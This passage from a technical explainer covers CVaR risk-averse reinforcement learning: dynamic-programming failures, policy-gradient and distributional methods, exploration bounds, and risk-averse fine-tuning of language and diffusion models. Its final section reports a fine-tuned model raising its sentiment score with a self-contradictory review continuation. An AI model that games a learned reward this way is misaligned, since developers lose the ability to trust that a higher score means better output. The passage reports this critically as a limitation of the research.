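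In the example, the adversary multiplies the probability of ending with 0 by 4/3, the maximum, which leaves a factor of 2/3 for the probability of reaching the choice. The level at the choice is therefore 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. The gamble scores only 5 at that level, so the agent correctly chooses the sure 10.

The method was attractive because a tail level always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easier to put on a grid than accumulated reward. The method also seemed to give the best policy for every starting α at once. Many researchers built on it, including Rigter and colleagues, who used it in the method they illustrated with a taxi.

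Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the method can fail no matter how fine the grid is. In their counterexample, α is 0.5 and a run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 always gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a risky action with a reward of −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

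If the agent plays safe, every run in the worst half returns 0, so the CVaR is 0. If it takes the risk, the worst half consists of the 20% of runs that return −50 and another 30% that return 10, so the CVaR is −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0.

The adversary can give state 1 any probability from 0 to 1, and the tail level there then equals that probability. For several of the adversary's choices, the values are:

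| Adversary's probability of state 1 | Value of risky action | Value of safe action | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 2 | 22 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The agent must choose an action before the adversary responds. The lowest value in the risky column is −14 and the lowest in the safe column is 0, so the agent can guarantee 0. Chow and colleagues' method takes the higher value in each row, then the lowest of those, which is 4. This swaps the order of the maximum over policies and the minimum over reweightings, which lets the agent choose its action after seeing the adversary's choice. A real agent can't do that, so no policy achieves a CVaR of 4.

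A finer grid can't fix the error, because the calculation gives 4 even with exact arithmetic. The error can also affect which policy the method returns. The two actions tie at the level of 0.6, where the method finds the value of 4, so it could return the risky action, whose true CVaR is −14.

Hau and colleagues proved that the decomposition correctly calculates the CVaR of a fixed policy that doesn't depend on the tail level, because that calculation has no maximum to swap. They also showed that a similar method works for VaR, because its formula takes a maximum over levels instead of a minimum, and two maximums can be swapped. Methods that track accumulated reward are unaffected.

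Godbout and Durand explained the failure in terms of risk-dependent policies, which choose an action from the current state and the current tail level. In the counterexample, such a policy might choose the safe action in state 1 at levels up to 0.6 and the risky one above that. Starting from α = 0.5, the calculation gives state 1 a level of 0.6, so the agent chooses the safe action. The worst half of its runs then all come from state 1, so the correct level there is 1. But the policy would choose the risky action at level 1, so the calculation never evaluates the safe action at the correct level. They proved that the reported value is right only if a single set of tail levels is consistent with both the worst runs and the actions the policy takes.

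Godbout and Durand also proved that there may be no single risk-dependent policy that is optimal for every starting α. In an extended version of the counterexample with three actions in state 1, each action is best for a different range of starting levels. The optimal policies for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach state 1 with a current level of 0.5, but each requires a different action there, so no rule based only on the state and current level can be optimal for all three. Godbout and Durand therefore recommend training a separate policy for each starting level of interest. Muni and colleagues can still solve for every α in one run because they track the remaining threshold instead of the current level.

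### Is it irrational to maximize static CVaR?

The example at α = 0.75 also shows that CVaR violates the independence axiom, one of the foundations of expected utility theory. The axiom says that a person who prefers lottery P to lottery Q should still prefer P when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third lottery R. Let P be the gamble, Q the sure 10 and R a sure 0. Under CVaR, the gamble ranks above the sure 10, but a 50% chance of the gamble ranks below a 50% chance of 10 when the outcome is otherwise 0.

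With b fixed, the agent satisfies the axiom, because it maximizes the expected value of a utility that rises one for one with the return up to b and is flat above it. CVaR violates the axiom because b depends on the lottery.

People violate the axiom too, but often in the opposite direction. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, most people preferred a guaranteed 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Lowering both probabilities made them more willing to take risks, while in the example it makes the CVaR maximizer more cautious.

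The main argument that such preferences are irrational is that they prevent an agent from carrying out its own plans. The agent plans to take the sure 10 but gambles when the time comes, so it ends up with a CVaR of 1.67 instead of 3.33. Someone could also exploit the agent by offering it two deals. At the start, it would pay 1 to have the gamble removed, since 3.33 − 1 is more than 1.67. At the choice, it would pay 20 to get the gamble back. It would then gamble, and whatever happened it would have less than if it had refused both deals (−1 instead of 0, −16 instead of 5, or 79 instead of 100). In the 1980s, the economist Peter Hammond argued more generally that an agent must satisfy the independence axiom if its choices match its earlier plans and depend only on the consequences still open to it.

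One reply is that the agent can avoid the problem by precommitting, or arranging in advance that it can't change its plan. This is easier for software than for people, because a developer can fix the policy before the run starts. Bäuerle and Ott's method does this by fixing the initial threshold. They also suggest using the threshold, rather than α, to describe the decision-maker's attitude to risk. The attitude then changes predictably as rewards come in, and the agent never has a reason to abandon its plan.

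Precommitment prevents the loss, but it doesn't show that following the plan is reasonable once the agent reaches the choice. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a stronger position, called resolute choice. A resolute agent sticks to the sure 10 without any lock because it regards the choice as part of a plan it had good reason to adopt. The agent never pays to unlock the gamble, so it can't be exploited.

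Critics object that a resolute agent lets its decision depend on something that can no longer happen, since the earlier risk of ending with 0 has passed by the time it chooses. Another agent with the same options and the same α, but no such earlier risk, would gamble. They argue that the two agents should choose alike because their futures are identical.

The economist Mark Machina answered that risks a person has already faced can still matter. His example resembles Diamond's fair lottery. A mother has one treat and two children, and she prefers tossing a coin for the treat to giving it to either child outright. After the toss, the losing child points out that she prefers a toss to choosing a winner, and asks her to toss again. She can reasonably refuse, because the child has already had a fair chance. Hammond assumes that such past chances are irrelevant, but someone with these preferences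 denies this.

This reply is more convincing for a developer than for an individual. If a developer runs the example policy 1,000 times, about 500 runs end in 0. The worst 750 runs include about half of those that reach the choice, so the developer has good reason to want the sure 10. But a patient who has survived the first stage of a treatment may reasonably want her doctor to consider only what can still happen to her, because the patients who did not survive are other people.

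Static CVaR also requires the developer to decide when a run starts. A taxi's run could be a single trip, a day or the life of the vehicle, and an agent whose run starts just before the choice in the example should gamble. Once the developer has fixed the starting point, an agent that replans should carry over its remaining threshold instead of restarting with the original α.

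## Training a policy from sampled runs

Dynamic programming requires a list of states and the probability of every transition. A robot that steers from camera images has too many states to list, and nobody can write down how likely one image is to follow another. Developers can still run the robot or a simulator and record what happens. Two families of algorithms learn cautious policies from such runs. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, while distributional methods first learn to predict the distribution of returns that follows each action.

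### Updating on the worst runs

The policy is usually a neural network that takes in the state and gives a probability for each action. A policy gradient method runs it N times, then changes the network's parameters slightly so that actions from runs with high returns become more likely. For the average return, the direction of the change is

∇E[R] = E[R × G], where G = Σ ∇ log π(a|s) over the steps of a run

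Here R is the return of a run, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. G is the direction of change in the parameters that makes the run's actions more likely. Luo and colleagues show that the transition probabilities drop out because they do not depend on these parameters. The method therefore needs no model of the environment.

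The formula for CVaR follows from the maximization over thresholds b. At the best b, which is the α-quantile q, a small change in b has no effect on the value. Only the effect of the policy on the expected shortfall remains:

∇CVaR = −(1/α) E[(q − R)+ × G]

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor's 2015 algorithm for optimizing CVaR runs the policy N times, finds the α-quantile of the returns, and updates the parameters using only the runs below it. With 100 runs and α = 0.05, only the five lowest returns affect the update. Suppose they are −90, −60, −50, −45 and −40. Subtracting the quantile, −40, from each return gives weights of −50, −20, −10, −5 and 0. The worst run supplies 59% of the total weight, and the fifth run only sets the quantile.

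Every weight is negative or zero, so the update makes the actions in the worst runs less likely. Other actions become more likely only because the probabilities must add up to one. The method also gives every action in a bad run the same weight, including actions that did not affect the result.

### Blindness to success

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) found in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that training can settle on a useless policy even when the runs include many examples of a good one, which is a more serious problem than wasted data.

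They demonstrated this in a maze where the agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses one point for each of the first 32 steps. A short path crosses a zone that has a guard in 20% of runs. The guard deducts a random number of points, averaging 32, so crossing the zone loses 6.4 points on average. The short path still has the best average return, but the deduction averages about 76 points in the worst 5% of crossings, so the longer path has the better CVaR at α = 0.05.

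Each update sampled 400 runs and used only the worst 20. At first about 70% of runs took the short path and 10% took the long one. Training correctly made the short path less likely, and by about the fifteenth update up to half the runs took the long path, but no long-path run was ever among the worst 20. The worst 20 soon consisted almost entirely of runs that wandered without reaching either the guard or the target, all with a return of −32. When all 20 runs have the same return, q − R is zero for each of them, so the update is zero. The finished policy stays away from both the guard and the target.

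More data does not help. Suppose a fraction β of the policy's runs tie for the worst return, and β is larger than α. Greenberg and colleagues proved that, with N runs per update, the chance of escaping within n updates is at most n × exp(−2N(β − α)²). For N = 400, β = 0.25 and α = 0.05, this is less than one in ten million even after a million updates. Starting from a policy already trained for the average return does not help either, because that policy takes the short path.

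### Raising α and choosing harder conditions

Returns vary partly because conditions differ between runs and partly because the policy tries different actions. Greenberg and colleagues combined two changes in an algorithm called CeSoR to train on the worst conditions without ignoring the best actions.

The first change is to start training at α = 1 and lower α steadily to its target over the first 80% of updates, so that successful runs influence the policy early on. With a target of α = 0.05, the update still uses the worst 41% of runs halfway through training.

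The second change is to oversample difficult conditions. After each batch, the algorithm makes the conditions from the worst runs more common in the next batch, and it reweights the runs to correct for this. If it raises the chance of a guard from 20% to 60%, for example, a run with a guard gets a weight of 0.2/0.6, or a third, and a run without one gets 0.8/0.4, or 2. A fifth of the runs keep the original conditions, in case the policy develops a new weakness. In theory, sampling only from the tail would cut the variance of the update by a factor of at least 1/α, which is 20 at α = 0.05. The real gain is smaller because the algorithm can only approximate the tail.

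Both changes are necessary in the maze. Lowering α gradually without oversampling produces a policy that takes the short path, and oversampling alone leaves the blindness in place. Together they find the long path:

| Method | Mean return | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient for the average | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

CeSoR's average return is 2 points lower than the first method's, but its return in the tail is 56 points higher. The standard CVaR method's average return is 36 points lower than the first method's, and its tail return is much worse than CeSoR's.

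In a second experiment, a policy decided each minute how many servers to rent. Its cost combined the rent with the time that users waited. A surge of requests occurred in about one hour in 72, and α was 0.01, so a policy had to handle surges well to achieve a low CVaR of cost. The policy trained for the average kept four servers and added more when needed. The standard CVaR policy kept eight running at all times. CeSoR kept five and added more during surges. Its CVaR of cost was 44% lower than that of the average-trained policy, though its average cost was 7% higher. It did better than the standard CVaR policy on both measures, with a CVaR 17% lower and an average cost 33% lower.

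The third test was a driving game in which the car ahead occasionally braked hard. At α = 0.01, CeSoR reduced the CVaR of cost by 28% compared with the baselines. The standard CVaR method had worse tail outcomes than the risk-neutral method, so training with a risk-averse objective does not guarantee a less risky policy.

CeSoR needs some control over the training conditions. A simulator provides this control, and a company testing cars could get some by choosing to drive at dangerous hours. A developer who cannot influence the conditions has to learn more from ordinary runs.

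### Learning from every run

Kim and Min (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient*, start by observing that two runs can be identical up to some point and then diverge by luck. The standard method keeps only the unlucky run, even though the first part they share is equally informative in both.

Kim and Min instead multiply each reward by the probability, predicted just after the reward arrives, that the run will end in the tail. If a run has a 30% chance of ending in the worst 5%, that step's reward is multiplied by 0.3. The expected total is the same as when tail runs get a weight of 1 and all others get 0, because the probability is the average of those weights. When the policy's choices depend only on the current state, the probability depends only on the time, the state and how far the accumulated reward is from the threshold. A separate model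 can learn to predict it from past runs. If many returns exactly equal the VaR, the reweighted objective can differ slightly from the true one.

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every run but counts any return R above a cap C as C, then trains the policy to maximize the average of min(R, C). If C is the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR, this objective leads to that policy, because min(R, C) equals C − (C − R)+ and maximizing its average is the same as minimizing the average shortfall below C. The method spreads the capped return over the steps as Muni and colleagues' redistribution does, so an ordinary policy gradient method can use it.

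Nobody knows the right cap in advance, so the algorithm moves its cap towards the current policy's VaR after each update, but never lets it fall below a chosen minimum. The CVaR of any known policy is a safe minimum, because it cannot exceed the best achievable CVaR, which cannot exceed the VaR of the best policy. The CVaR of a policy that does nothing is often a convenient choice.

Mead and colleagues tested this on a harder version of the guarded maze in which the step penalty never stops, so wandering is heavily penalized. They trained each method with six random seeds at α = 0.05. One baseline applied proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular policy gradient method that limits the size of each update, to the worst 5% of runs.

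| Method | Learned the long path | Learned the short path | Never reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO on the worst 5% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Return capping was also tested on a version of Bäuerle and Ott's betting game, with 16 tokens, six bets and an 80% chance of winning each. At α = 0.2, the standard method learned to bet almost nothing, although careful betting has a positive CVaR. Return capping did better than both baselines. Its advantage was smaller in a navigation task at α = 0.05, where PPO on the worst runs did about as well as return capping in six of eight attempts but failed to reach the goal in the other two.

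Whether the method works can depend on the minimum cap. In the mazes, setting the minimum to the theoretically correct value made training settle on the short path. A much lower minimum worked better because path length then made no difference at first, which gave the policy time to discover the longer path. In a spacecraft-landing task, the low minimum was unreliable, so Mead and colleagues had to set the minimum to the CVaR of a policy trained for the average return. Training that policy took an extra 400,000 steps.

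*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a second update, based on VaR, to the standard one. VaR is compatible with dynamic programming, which can learn from every run. Because CVaR is the average of the VaRs at all levels below α, the two updates have the same objective, and combining them doesn't change which policy is best.

For each run, the algorithm draws a level between 0 and α and uses the corresponding quantile of the return as a target. It subtracts rewards from the target as they arrive and works out which quantile the remainder represents in the new state. In the simplest version, an action taken at level 0.1 gets a credit of 0.1 if the result beats the target and a penalty of 0.9 if it falls short, so successful runs count, but less than failures. Luo and Delage have not proved that the VaR update converges from an arbitrary starting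 point, but they can reduce its weight to zero during training so that only the standard method is in use at the end.

They compared most of these repairs on three tasks, with ten seeds each:

| Method | Maze, α = 0.1 | Spacecraft landing, α = 0.2 | Balancing a pole, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | Failed | Learned slowly | Cautious but slow to learn |
| Predictive reweighting | Failed after early progress | Failed | High return, not consistently cautious |
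| Return capping | High return, cautious for only some seeds | High return, less cautious | High return, not consistently cautious |
| Quantile gradients | Cautious for all seeds | High return and cautious | High return and cautious |

Each update used only 20 runs, so in the maze the standard method had two runs in its tail, and one of those only set the quantile. Luo and Delage removed PPO's limit on updates to make the comparison fair, so return capping may do better in the form its developers recommend. They left out CeSoR because it needs control over the environment.

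The comparison is also limited to tasks with an obvious cautious choice, such as avoiding a noisy landing area. Luo and Delage rejected two common tests with simulated walking robots because a policy could earn a high return by wandering near the start, so it was unclear what counted as caution. Good results in such small tasks do not show which method would work best for a complicated machine.

### Learning the whole return distribution

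A critic is a learned function that predicts the return that will follow an action. An ordinary critic predicts the average. It updates its prediction towards the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next state. Distributional reinforcement learning, which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced in 2017, applies the same idea to the whole distribution:

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as r + γZ(s′, a′)

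Z(s, a) is the random return after taking action a in state s, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action.

One way to store the distribution is to fix a grid of possible returns, called atoms, and learn a probability for each. Suppose the atoms are 0, 10, 20 and so on, γ is 0.9 and the reward is 3. An atom at 10 in the next state becomes 0.9 × 10 + 3 = 12. This is not on the grid, so the algorithm gives 80% of its probability to the atom at 10 and 20% to the atom at 20, which keeps the mean at 12. It then adjusts the critic towards the resulting distribution.

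The other common way to represent the return distribution is to fix the probability levels and learn the quantiles. When a sampled return is above the estimated 5% quantile, the estimate goes up by 0.05 of a small step, and when it is below, the estimate goes down by 0.95 of a step. These changes balance when 5% of the samples fall below the estimate. With 100 evenly spaced quantiles, the CVaR at α = 0.05 is the average of the lowest five.

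With either kind of critic, an agent can compute the CVaR for each available action and take the one with the highest. Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, tested a variant that maximizes half the mean plus half the VaR at α = 0.1. Their three tasks are three-by-three grids with risky and safe routes:

| Task | Mean, ordinary method | VaR, ordinary method | Mean, cautious method | VaR, cautious method |
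|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky rewards | 0.300 | −1.246 | 0.100 | −0.126 |
| Risky transitions | 0.703 | 0.118 | 0.625 | 0.346 |
| Both | 0.347 | −1.030 | 0.333 | 0.018 |

Caution reduces average return by very different amounts across the tasks. In the third, the agent gives up 0.014 of average return to raise the VaR by more than 1, while in the first it gives up two-thirds. VaR works here because the bad outcomes are common enough to affect it. For instance, the risky goal in the first task gives −1 a quarter of the time.

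Comparing every action is impossible when actions vary continuously, as the force on a robot's joint does. In *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020) train a second network to choose the action, adjusting that network in the direction that raises the critic's CVaR. They tested the resulting policies on simulated walking robots, adding random disturbances to the forces the policies chose. Mild caution worked well, with α = 0.9 giving the best policy for one robot and α = 0.5 the most robust policy for another. Their critic represents each distribution with 51 samples, so at α = 0.05 the CVaR would depend on only two of them.

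Learning the whole distribution of returns doesn't prevent blindness to success. In Greenberg and colleagues' guarded maze, a quantile critic that chose actions by CVaR throughout training had a mean and CVaR of −32, the same as the standard policy gradient. The critic learns from every run, but the policy still avoids actions with a bad tail of returns before it has learned how to succeed. Training a critic for the average return and then switching to CVaR gave a lower CVaR of −39. The critic's distributions described the returns that would follow if all later actions maximized the average, but the policy now chose those actions by CVaR.

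### Why choosing by CVaR at each step can fail

A critic with perfect predictions can still lead to the wrong policy. In the earlier example with α = 0.75, an agent that compares the CVaRs of its options when it reaches the choice takes the gamble on 5 or 100, although the sure 10 gives a better CVaR when measured from the start of the run.

The critic then correctly predicts the gambling policy's low static CVaR rather than its much higher nested CVaR, because it pools all the final returns instead of applying CVaR again at each step. Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that this way of choosing actions can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR.

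Their correction tracks the remaining threshold, as Bäuerle and Ott's method does, and uses the critic's distributions to find the action with the smallest expected shortfall below that threshold. With a starting threshold of 10, the agent takes the guaranteed 10.

The starting threshold still has to be right. If the critic currently describes the gambling policy, the 0.75-quantile at the start is 5. Neither action can lead to an outcome below 5, so they tie, and the correction does not favor changing the policy. Mead and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which Lim and Malik's method performed poorly next to policy gradients.

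Some developers deliberately choose nested CVaR, accepting that it measures something other than the CVaR of the total return. In *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning*, Wu, Lei and Huang (2026) use it to train an agent to trade Bitcoin. Their algorithm has an inner loop that estimates the VaR for each state and action, and an outer loop that uses the estimate to update the value. The outer loop can magnify errors in the estimate. For a sampled outcome x below the estimated VaR b, the CVaR formula gives x/α − b(1 − α)/α. At α = 0.2 this is 5x − 4b, which multiplies an error in b by 4. At α = 0.05 the error is multiplied by 19.

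Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting the step sizes during training and spreading early samples across all actions. Across 20 seeds, the average amount by which the learned values violated the nested equation fell from 1.22 to 0.19. On later data not used in training, the agent earned 23.6% after trading costs with 9.6% volatility, while buying and holding Bitcoin earned 35.4% with 47.9% volatility. Putting a fifth of the money in Bitcoin and the rest in cash would have given about the same volatility as the agent but earned only about 7%. The agent therefore did more than invest less, although one stretch of price history is weak evidence about rare crashes.

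### Exploration and the number of runs needed

An agent that avoids every action with a bad tail may never find out that the tail came from a few unlucky tries. Keramati and colleagues therefore make the critic's distributions optimistic. If the agent has tried an action n times in a state, the algorithm subtracts c/√n from the estimated probability of falling at or below each return, stopping at zero, where c is a constant. It moves the subtracted probability to the highest possible return.

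For example, suppose an action returned 0 in 10 of 100 tries and 10 in the other 90, and the highest possible return is 20. With c = 0.5, the algorithm moves a probability of 0.05 from 0 to 20. This raises the CVaR at α = 0.2 from 5 to 7.5, which makes the agent more likely to try the action again. If the same proportions hold after 10,000 tries, the shift is only 0.005 and the CVaR is 5.25. The algorithm is therefore optimistic about rarely tried actions, and becomes less so as it gathers more data on them.

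Keramati and colleagues proved that, if c is large enough, then with a stated probability the estimates for a fixed policy are at least as high as the true CVaRs for all states, actions and levels α at once. The required c grows only logarithmically with the number of states and actions. They did not prove that the search for a better policy converges. In simulations of machine replacement, diabetes treatment and HIV treatment, their algorithm found good policies substantially faster than simpler ways of exploring.

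A smaller α requires more exploration. In the example, a shift of 0.05 removes a quarter of the worst 20% of outcomes but would replace all of the worst 5%. To keep the shift below a tenth of the tail, the agent must try each action 10,000 times at α = 0.05, compared with 625 times at α = 0.2.

In *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023), Wang, Kallus and Sun studied how much a better algorithm can help with this problem. They measure regret, the gap between the best achievable CVaR and the CVaR of the policy in use, summed over K runs. With S states, A actions and returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(SAK/α). Their algorithm matches this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, when returns vary continuously in a suitable way. Without that condition, their guarantee weakens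 to √(SAK)/α.

Dividing by K gives the average gap per run. Making this gap as small at α = 0.05 as at α = 1 takes about 20 times as many runs under the better rate and about 400 times as many under the general guarantee. Unlike in the bounds for nested CVaR, these factors don't multiply with each extra step.

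## Applying risk aversion to language models and other generative models

A language model is also a policy that developers can train from sampled runs. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the run ends when the answer is complete. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three stages. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then ask people to choose the better of two answers, and fit a reward model that scores answers to match those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model produced by the first stage. Training usually aims for the highest average score, so many harmless answers can offset an occasional vicious one.

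### Answers, prompts and users

Scores vary because the model samples its answers at random, because some prompts are harder than others, and because people disagree about what a good answer is. A developer can apply conditional value-at-risk to any of these sources of variation.

Suppose that for any prompt, one model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, while another always gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts and never to the rest. Both have the same CVaR over all answers pooled, just as the shared-risk and fixed-victim policies did. The first model looks worse if we compute the CVaR of each prompt's answers and then average over prompts, while the second looks worse if we average each prompt's scores first and then compute the CVaR over prompts. CVaR over prompts matters more when users can choose prompts maliciously, because anyone who finds a prompt that always fails can reuse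 it.

### Fine-tuning on the worst answers

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, changed the last stage of RLHF to concentrate on low-scoring answers. They start from a model already trained on positive or non-toxic text. Each update then has four steps:

1. The model writes one answer to each prompt in a random batch.
2. A fixed reward model scores the answers.
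3. The algorithm keeps only the answers with the lowest scores.
4. The policy gradient method PPO adjusts the model using these answers. Their scores include a penalty that grows as the new model makes them more likely than the starting model did. The algorithm strengthens the penalty when the model has drifted too far and weakens it when the model has drifted less than intended.

Early in training, the algorithm keeps the whole batch. It then steadily reduces the fraction it keeps to α, so if α is 0.2, it keeps 60% of the answers halfway through the reduction. This schedule comes from Greenberg and colleagues' CeSoR, but unlike CeSoR, the algorithm doesn't oversample difficult conditions.

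Because the algorithm picks the worst answers from the whole batch, it mostly trains on the prompts the model handles worst. It only approximates the CVaR policy gradient, since PPO compares each score with a critic's prediction instead of the α-quantile.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters. It had to continue film reviews positively and continue other texts without toxicity. The table gives average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts among 5,000, and higher is better:

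| Model | Film reviews | Jigsaw comments | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Trained on good examples | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Ordinary RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

The toxicity results are more reliable than the film review results. Their standard deviations over three training runs were below 0.1, compared with 0.37 and 0.51 for the two kinds of RLHF on film reviews. On GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the film review score rose from −1.51 with ordinary RLHF to −1.11 with the risk-averse version, but that comparison used one training run covering only 70% of the training data.

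These figures are averages over the worst prompts, not the worst answers, so they do not show how bad the model's rare failures are. The risk-averse model also scored higher than ordinary RLHF across all prompts, which is surprising for a method that discards its best answers. This is possibly because it moved further from the starting model. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable ordinary text is under the model, was 47.4 on film reviews, compared with 44.3 for ordinary RLHF. Ordinary RLHF with a weaker penalty might therefore achieve some of the same improvement. Increasing risk aversion by lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average score from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

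### One model for every α

A company might want a small α for medical questions and a larger one for fiction, but Chaudhary and colleagues' method needs a separate model for each value. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a single model that takes α as an input along with the prompt.

For each prompt, the algorithm draws a value of α and samples several answers. A second network predicts the threshold b below which the worst fraction α of answers to that prompt fall. It learns this threshold the way a distributional critic learns a quantile. An answer with a penalized score G gets a credit of b − (b − G)+/α, the expression from the variational formula for CVaR. With b = 5 and α = 0.1, an answer scoring 4 gets −5, while answers scoring 6 and 60 both get 5.

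This objective averages the CVaRs of the individual prompts. It therefore reduces the risk of sampling an unusually bad answer to a given prompt, but it gives a prompt whose answers are all harmful no more weight than any other.

Writing α into the prompt gave only limited control. Letting α change the model's attention parameters, which control how the model combines information from different parts of the text, worked better. A small network turns α into a mixture of five sets of adjustments, adding about 1% to the number of parameters.

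Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They then tested it at levels in between. The table gives the CVaR at each test level:

| Model | Harmlessness, α = 0.2 | Harmlessness, α = 0.8 | Film reviews, α = 0.2 | Film reviews, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Trained at α = 0.1 only | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
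| Trained at α = 0.9 only | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Separate model for each test level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One model with α as an input | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The single model nearly matches the separately trained ones. On harmlessness, the model trained only at α = 0.1 also nearly matches them, even when the test level is 0.8. Caution barely reduced performance on that task, so there was little reason to adjust the level of caution. The trade-off is larger for film reviews, though the difference of 0.11 at α = 0.8 is smaller than the standard deviation across five training runs.

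Liu and colleagues leave open how a company should choose α. They also warn that someone could use the input to make a model less cautious, and recommend restricting the input to a tested range in high-stakes uses.

### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. Developers can steer this process without retraining the model. At each step, the sampler produces several candidates, estimates the final cost each would lead to, and picks one at random, favoring those with lower estimated costs.

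In *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, Liang and Yu (2026) steer a diffusion model at inference time using a mixture of the mean and the CVaR of cost, with a penalty for departing from the original model. They write the CVaR level as 0.8, which means the worst 20% of costs, or α = 0.2.

For a fixed threshold b, optimizing CVaR alone is the same as ordinary steering with an adjusted cost. The adjusted cost is b for any image with a cost of b or less, and b plus 1/α times the excess for any other image. The best sampler multiplies each image's original probability by exp(−adjusted cost/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The temperature τ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model.

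Suppose b = 1, α = 0.2 and τ = 1. An image with a cost of 2 has an adjusted cost of 6, so steering reduces its probability by a factor of e⁵, or about 150, relative to an image with a cost of 1. With the original costs, the factor would be e, or about 2.7.

The remaining task is to find the best b. The objective can have several local minima as b varies, so Liang and Yu add a small penalty for moving b away from a chosen center. A strong enough penalty leaves only one minimum. They find it by testing two values of b that divide the current interval into thirds, discarding the outer third next to the worse value, and repeating.

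They compared the sampler with ordinary steering on artificial data and on cat pictures from Stable Diffusion. Lower is better for cost, and higher is better for the image score, which measures how well the picture compresses:

| Sampler | Artificial data, mean cost | Artificial data, CVaR of cost | Images, mean score | Images, mean of worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.37 | 8.38 | −96.0 | −123.4 |
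| Steering by average cost | 0.71 | 1.34 | −73.0 | −89.7 |
| Steering by CVaR | 0.59 | 1.02 | −67.1 | −78.4 |

On a second image score, predicted beauty, the tail improved by only 0.02 on a base of about 5.5.

CVaR steering improves even the averages, probably because multiplying the excess costs makes the steering stronger at the same temperature. Liang and Yu partly address this by varying the temperature on the artificial data, where CVaR steering gave a better trade-off between avoiding high costs and producing samples that are likely under the original model.

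Their guarantee limits the total variation distance between the sampler's output distribution and the ideal steered distribution. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of images. If it is at most 0.01, harmful images can be at most one percentage point more common than under ideal steering. But the guarantee doesn't limit how common they are under ideal steering.

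The bound also becomes very weak for small α, because it multiplies the error in the estimated future costs by a factor that grows exponentially with 1/α. If costs range from 0 to 1 and τ = 1, the factor is about 150 at α = 0.2 and about 490 million at α = 0.05. The proof assumes that a linear model can predict the relevant quantities and that the sampler draws exactly from the steered distribution at each step. The main experiments used neural networks for the predictions and a limited number of candidates, so the guarantee does not cover them.

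### Low scores and real harm

Improving the tail of a learned score doesn't necessarily improve the tail of real harm. Suppose one answer in 100 is harmful, and the reward model gives low scores to only four-fifths of these. If the rest get ordinary scores, they never enter the tail, and training does nothing to prevent them. Training could remove every low-scoring harmful answer and produce an excellent CVaR, but one answer in 500 would still be harmful.

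The reward model can also wrongly score harmless answers as harmful. A small α makes this more serious, because selecting the lowest-scoring answers also selects those scored too low by mistake. The reward model probably had the least training data on the rarest kinds of answer.

A model's score can improve without its text getting better. In one example from Chaudhary and colleagues, the prompt for a film review ends with "This movie was awful. The plot was stupid. The acting", and the risk-averse model continues "was fantastic and I loved." The sentiment score rises from −2.99 to 0.69, although the review now contradicts itself.

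As a partial check with a different scorer, Liu and colleagues had Gemma 4, a language model from Google, rate the safety of answers from 0 to 10. On the harmlessness task, it never rated the original model's answers as safer than the risk-conditioned model's. This is evidence that the improvement doesn't depend entirely on the reward model used in training. But these comparisons show which model's answers are usually safer, not how harmful the worst ones are, and a second language model may make some of the same mistakes as the reward model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did no human evaluation, and suggest asking people to score several answers to each prompt and averaging the worst scores.

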